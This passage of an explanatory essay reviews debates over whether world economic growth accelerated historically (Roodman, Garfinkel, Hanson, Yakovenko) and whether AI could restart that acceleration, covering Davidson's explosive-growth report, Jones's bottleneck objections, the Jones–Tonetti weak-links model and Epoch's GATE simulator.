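where f is the proposed trend and e is the error. If e can be anything, every trend fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A fair comparison has to state how the errors behave, usually by assuming that they are independent of one another. If a curve is too low for fifty years in a row, the errors are clearly not independent, and the curve probably has the wrong shape.

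Garfinkel called both criticisms valid. He proposed that accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 would support the acceleration hypothesis only if, under a plausible model of the noise, B was not significantly below 0.5. He also explained that he and Roodman were asking partly different questions. He mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution, for which the earlier data matter most. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, so he had no reason to exclude the last three centuries.

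Roodman's own curve does not meet his standard very well, because its errors fail the test for independence. He conceded that the accelerations might be "best seen as episodic", and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. His favourite part of Garfinkel's review was the radiocarbon evidence.

But Hanson denied that jumps make an explosion much less likely. In the final version of his paper, he found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the mode before. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in "days, not years". If "a few hundred" means 300, the growth rate has risen with output as though B were about 0.8, which is higher than Roodman's estimate. If such jumps continued forever, each mode would last about a hundredth as long as the one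 before, so output would still become infinite by a fixed date. Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits first.

Garfinkel agreed that two past jumps are a reason to expect another. He thought they could put the chance of at least one more above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions, but still below what extrapolating the smooth curve would suggest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, noted in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes that if modern growth is a new mode, an even faster one might follow. Such forecasts rest on only two or three cases. Roodman also knew of no simple theory that produces jumps. He said that Hanson's sum, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible.

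### Evidence since 2020

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a break around 1700. Before the break, his equation for the yearly growth rate is

growth rate = (1/2,800) × (1 + N/390 million)

where N is population. While N is small, growth is almost exactly exponential, at about 0.036% a year, and the population doubles roughly every 1,900 years. This describes the period up to about 3000 BCE. The second term then becomes noticeable, and growth gradually speeds up. From about 1693 the same equation fits only with new numbers, 593 in place of 2,800 and 443 million in place of 390 million. At the population of that time, about 580 million, the change raises growth from roughly 0.09% to 0.39% a year. The first curve would have exploded in 3130, and the second would do so in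 2030. Since 2000, actual population has fallen below the second curve, and Yakovenko expects it to peak around 2030.

The break supports Garfinkel, but in Yakovenko's equation the growth rate also rises with population before 1700, which supports a weak form of Kremer's idea. Between 10,000 BCE and 1693, population grew about 130-fold and the growth rate rose about 2.5-fold. That corresponds to an average B of just under 0.2, far below Roodman's estimate and well inside Garfinkel's interval.

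Yakovenko attributes the break to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. This explanation fits the timing poorly, because coal mattered little to world growth before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel had pointed out to Christiano. The fit is also not independent confirmation, because Yakovenko's early figures come from HYDE 3.3, and Newberry found the previous version of HYDE essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones except for recent figures and some regional estimates.

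Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He divided the record into three periods of hyperbolic growth (10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950), separated by transitions, and found no early stagnation or industrial take-off. It is hard to put much trust in a pattern of ancient growth when one analyst finds exponential growth in the same millennia where another finds hyperbolic growth.

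Archaeology could provide population figures that do not come from McEvedy and Jones. In 2020 Garfinkel expected Alex Lintz's more rigorous analysis of the radiocarbon data to replace most of what Garfinkel had written about it, but Lintz does not appear to have published the results. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, combined two large databases to measure how often population fell after farming arrived. They noted that nobody yet knew whether such booms and busts were a normal part of early farming or depended on local conditions.

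To establish a long acceleration, researchers would need independent population estimates that show B above 0 before 1500, with a stated model of the errors. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen more than eightfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE but only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, so the largest predicted change is in the period with the worst data. Supporters of separate jumps would need to show that growth stayed roughly level between the two revolutions across many regions. They would also need a theory of what sets off a jump, since without one they can fit the dates of past jumps but have little basis for predicting the next.

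## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

The ancient figures are too unreliable to show how growth sped up, so the case for another acceleration rests largely on theory. Much of Roodman's report is about that theory. He wanted to know why standard economic models produce steady growth when growth has not been steady over the long run of history.

### Why growth is steady in Solow's model

Robert Solow's 1950s model treats the economy as one large factory. In the version Roodman describes, the factory has four inputs: labour, capital (such as machines and buildings), human capital (people's skills), and technology (knowledge of how to combine the other three). People consume most of the output and invest some in machines and education. Capital and human capital are endogenous because they grow through reinvestment. Labour and technology are exogenous, meaning the economist using the model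 sets their growth rates.

Because of that decision, output in the long run grows at a rate set by labour and technology, and if those grow steadily, so does output. Reinvestment alone cannot keep growth going because, with a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before. Solow had good reasons for this approach, since he did not claim to know what drives invention, and steady growth matched the recent record of industrial countries. But his assumption also implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents, which is hard to believe.

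Roodman made all four inputs endogenous. In his simplest example, each starts at 1 and the economy produces 1 unit of output a year. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, since people could build a second copy of everything. Doubling technology doubles it again. Over each generation, every input gains as many units as the economy was producing a year at the start:

| Generation | Each input | Yearly output | Growth in output |
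|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – |
| First | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

Roodman stopped at 36, and the last row extends his example by the same rule. If technology stayed at 1, output would go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The example ignores the possibility that ideas get harder to find. In his technical paper, Roodman allows for this with a number φ. If φ is 0, a given research budget always adds the same amount to technology. If φ is −1, the budget adds half as much once technology has doubled, and if φ is −3, it adds an eighth as much. Roodman got a value of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, so ideas seem to have become much harder to find. But with the other settings he chose for illustration, the model is unstable whenever φ is above −9. Steady growth would require φ to be exactly −9,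 and there is no reason to expect that value.

The model's instability can also lead to decline. Roodman ran the model twice from a Stone Age starting point, with capital, skills and technology each set at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy exploded around 1800, a date he had chosen the starting value to match. The second started with about 0.3% less of each and dwindled away.

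Roodman's simulation of an economy that exhausts its resources repeats the first run, except that resources slowly renew themselves and each unit of output uses up a hundredth of a unit of them. Resources matter little at first, since losing half of them would reduce output by only about 7%. But production is impossible without any, and the faster the economy grows, the sooner it runs out of them.

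### How AI could replace the missing people

These models assume that more output leads to more people. In rich countries that stopped being true around 1880, when families began having fewer children even as they grew wealthier. Davidson (2021) argues in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that this is why growth stopped accelerating. New ideas still made people richer, but the extra wealth no longer led to more people who could have further ideas. World growth kept rising until about 1960 because poorer countries were catching up.

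Roodman's equations can show how much difference this makes. His condition for instability amounts to adding 1/(1 − φ) to the weights of the other endogenous inputs, where an input's weight is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. If the total is above 1, growth cannot settle at a steady rate. Labour, capital and skills each have a weight of 0.3 in his illustration. With φ at −3, the totals are

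labour endogenous: 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.15

labour exogenous: 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.85

The second total leaves out a very small adjustment for education. With these settings, removing labour from the feedback loop is enough to make accelerating growth steady, and restoring it would restart the acceleration. But the result also depends on ideas being hard to find. If φ were above about −1.5, growth would have kept accelerating without the extra people.

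In the longer Coefficient Giving report, Davidson reached a similar conclusion from a range of growth models. He thought it about 75% likely that population growth was ultimately behind the steady rise in incomes, because it supplied more and more researchers as ideas got harder to find. Roodman had doubts about this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. If Davidson is right, though, income growth should slow as population growth does. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling about every 50 years by 2100.

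AI could prevent that slowdown by taking the place of the missing people. Davidson imagines making laptops a billion at a time. The first billion would raise productivity, but after ten billion another batch would hardly help, because nobody would be left to use it. If people could also make AI systems that did the work on those laptops, they could keep expanding both. More output would again lead to more workers and researchers, as it did when more food meant more people.

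Restarting the acceleration requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting companies and running factories. In some models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays faster only if automation continues. Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that automating research alone would probably be enough for explosive growth, even if people still did much of the work in producing goods. He also pointed out that this theoretical argument would still hold if Garfinkel were right about ancient growth, although it would lose some historical support.

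Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then leads to growth of 30% a year. The first estimate is a forecast about AI from 2021 and has dated more than the second. If such AI were certain to arrive, the same reasoning would put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third.

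### Reading the curve as a timetable

If AI is the most likely cause of a new acceleration, Roodman's curve could be read as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by roughly 20% to 30% a year. On the curve that explodes in 2047, growth reaches 20% a year around 2037, and GWP passes ten times its 2019 level around 2039.

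These dates are a poor guide to AI. The curve contains no information about chips, algorithms or what AI systems can do, and its explosion date has already moved later as newer data came in. Forecasts that use evidence about AI itself should take precedence. The curve is more useful as evidence against the view that a large rise in growth would be unprecedented.

AI researchers call such an acceleration takeoff. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years still takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary by any historical standard. On Roodman's curve, the first four-year doubling runs from about 2034 to 2038 and the first one-year doubling begins around the end of 2043, so its takeoff is slow. The same is true of any smooth curve with a scale effect below 2. A fast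 takeoff would require a sharp break, such as a sudden jump to one of Hanson's new growth modes.

### Why 30% growth might not happen

American income per person has grown steadily through electrification, cars and computers, with no sign of speeding up. When researchers surveyed experts on growth up to 2100, all of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year. Davidson noted that the researchers had shown the experts figures for the twentieth century, but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI. The experts also rated their expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

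The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might rise tenfold again. Jones replied that this ratio depends on the ancient growth rate chosen. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite, but nobody would infer that infinite growth is possible. He argued that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

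He also asked readers to consider what such growth would involve. At 30% a year, incomes would be about 700 times higher after 25 years. Americans today have roughly 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation, so a single generation would have to achieve a gain several times as large. People would have to replace equipment and buildings almost as soon as they finished them. Owners and workers who stood to lose would try to stop it, and Jones pointed out that most people already live in countries that fail to make full use of existing technology.

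Davidson accepted that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate and was less inclined to rely on it as a result, but he still found the argument somewhat persuasive. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. He also suggested an easier route to enormous growth. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people consumed goods and services worth $1 million a year. If AI gave everyone what those people had, output per person would rise 100-fold, which takes about 18 years at 30% a year. Davidson thought this would not need much new infrastructure. That seems optimistic, since people who spend $1 million a year tend to have large houses and travel a lot, and eight billion people living that way would need land and transport. His examples of medical advice, teaching and legal work are more convincing, because AI systems can supply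 those without new roads or buildings.

Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks could hold back growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls, and they spend more of their income on things that have not become cheaper. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the whole economy. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them would not make journeys faster. Research has similar limits, since a physicist with a brilliant theory may have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test it.

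Jones also wrote that machine learning was far from taking over general cognitive work. That claim has become less convincing since then, but the argument about bottlenecks does not depend on it.

### How much could a few tasks hold back?

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have put numbers on this objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose AI does some set of tasks with infinite productivity, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If people now spend a share s of GDP on the automated tasks, total output is multiplied by

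(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The formula gives these results:

| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
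| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row assumes that AI automates half of all labour, and labour earns about two-thirds of GDP. Even with infinite productivity in the automated half, output rises by only 19% if σ is 0.3. Spread over ten years, that would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

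However, the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, they would double the labour in those jobs, and the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. The results also vary greatly with σ, especially when AI can do nearly everything. If σ is 0.75, a 5% remainder is hardly a constraint.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated an economy in which automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible. They based one version on American private business since 1950, where machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. In that version, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second version assumes that machines throughout the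 economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, and becomes infinite around 2060 as the last weak links disappear.

So a model designed around bottlenecks can still produce an explosion, though a slower one than many people expect from AI. The slow version depends on some uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic." If the true automation rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of the gap in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

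Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, added that weak links might make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. Faster growth requires AI to automate nearly all of the links, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

### Other estimates and the evidence so far

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), a model that lets users vary many of these assumptions. In the model, investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more investment. Users can choose how much the tasks AI can't do limit output, whether displaced workers find other jobs, and how much it costs to expand factories quickly. They can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

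Some of the model's simplifications favour fast growth. It assumes that an ideal planner decides how much to invest, normally with perfect foresight, and that a shortage of training data cannot slow AI down. Other simplifications favour slower growth, such as leaving out all productivity growth that does not come from AI.

Davidson has since moved to the research organisation Forethought. In a September 2026 article listed on his Forethought page, he argues that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, but will not prevent it.

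Forecasts for the next fifteen years differ widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, gives 13% growth in 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner. In 2021, Davidson thought economic trends made explosive growth unlikely for about twenty years.

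So far, output statistics show no acceleration. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. If American growth is still near 2% in 2030, the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two versions will have been wrong, at least about the timing. Learning from such figures whether an explosion is possible at all will be much harder, because in the slower version an economy that eventually automates everything grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks.
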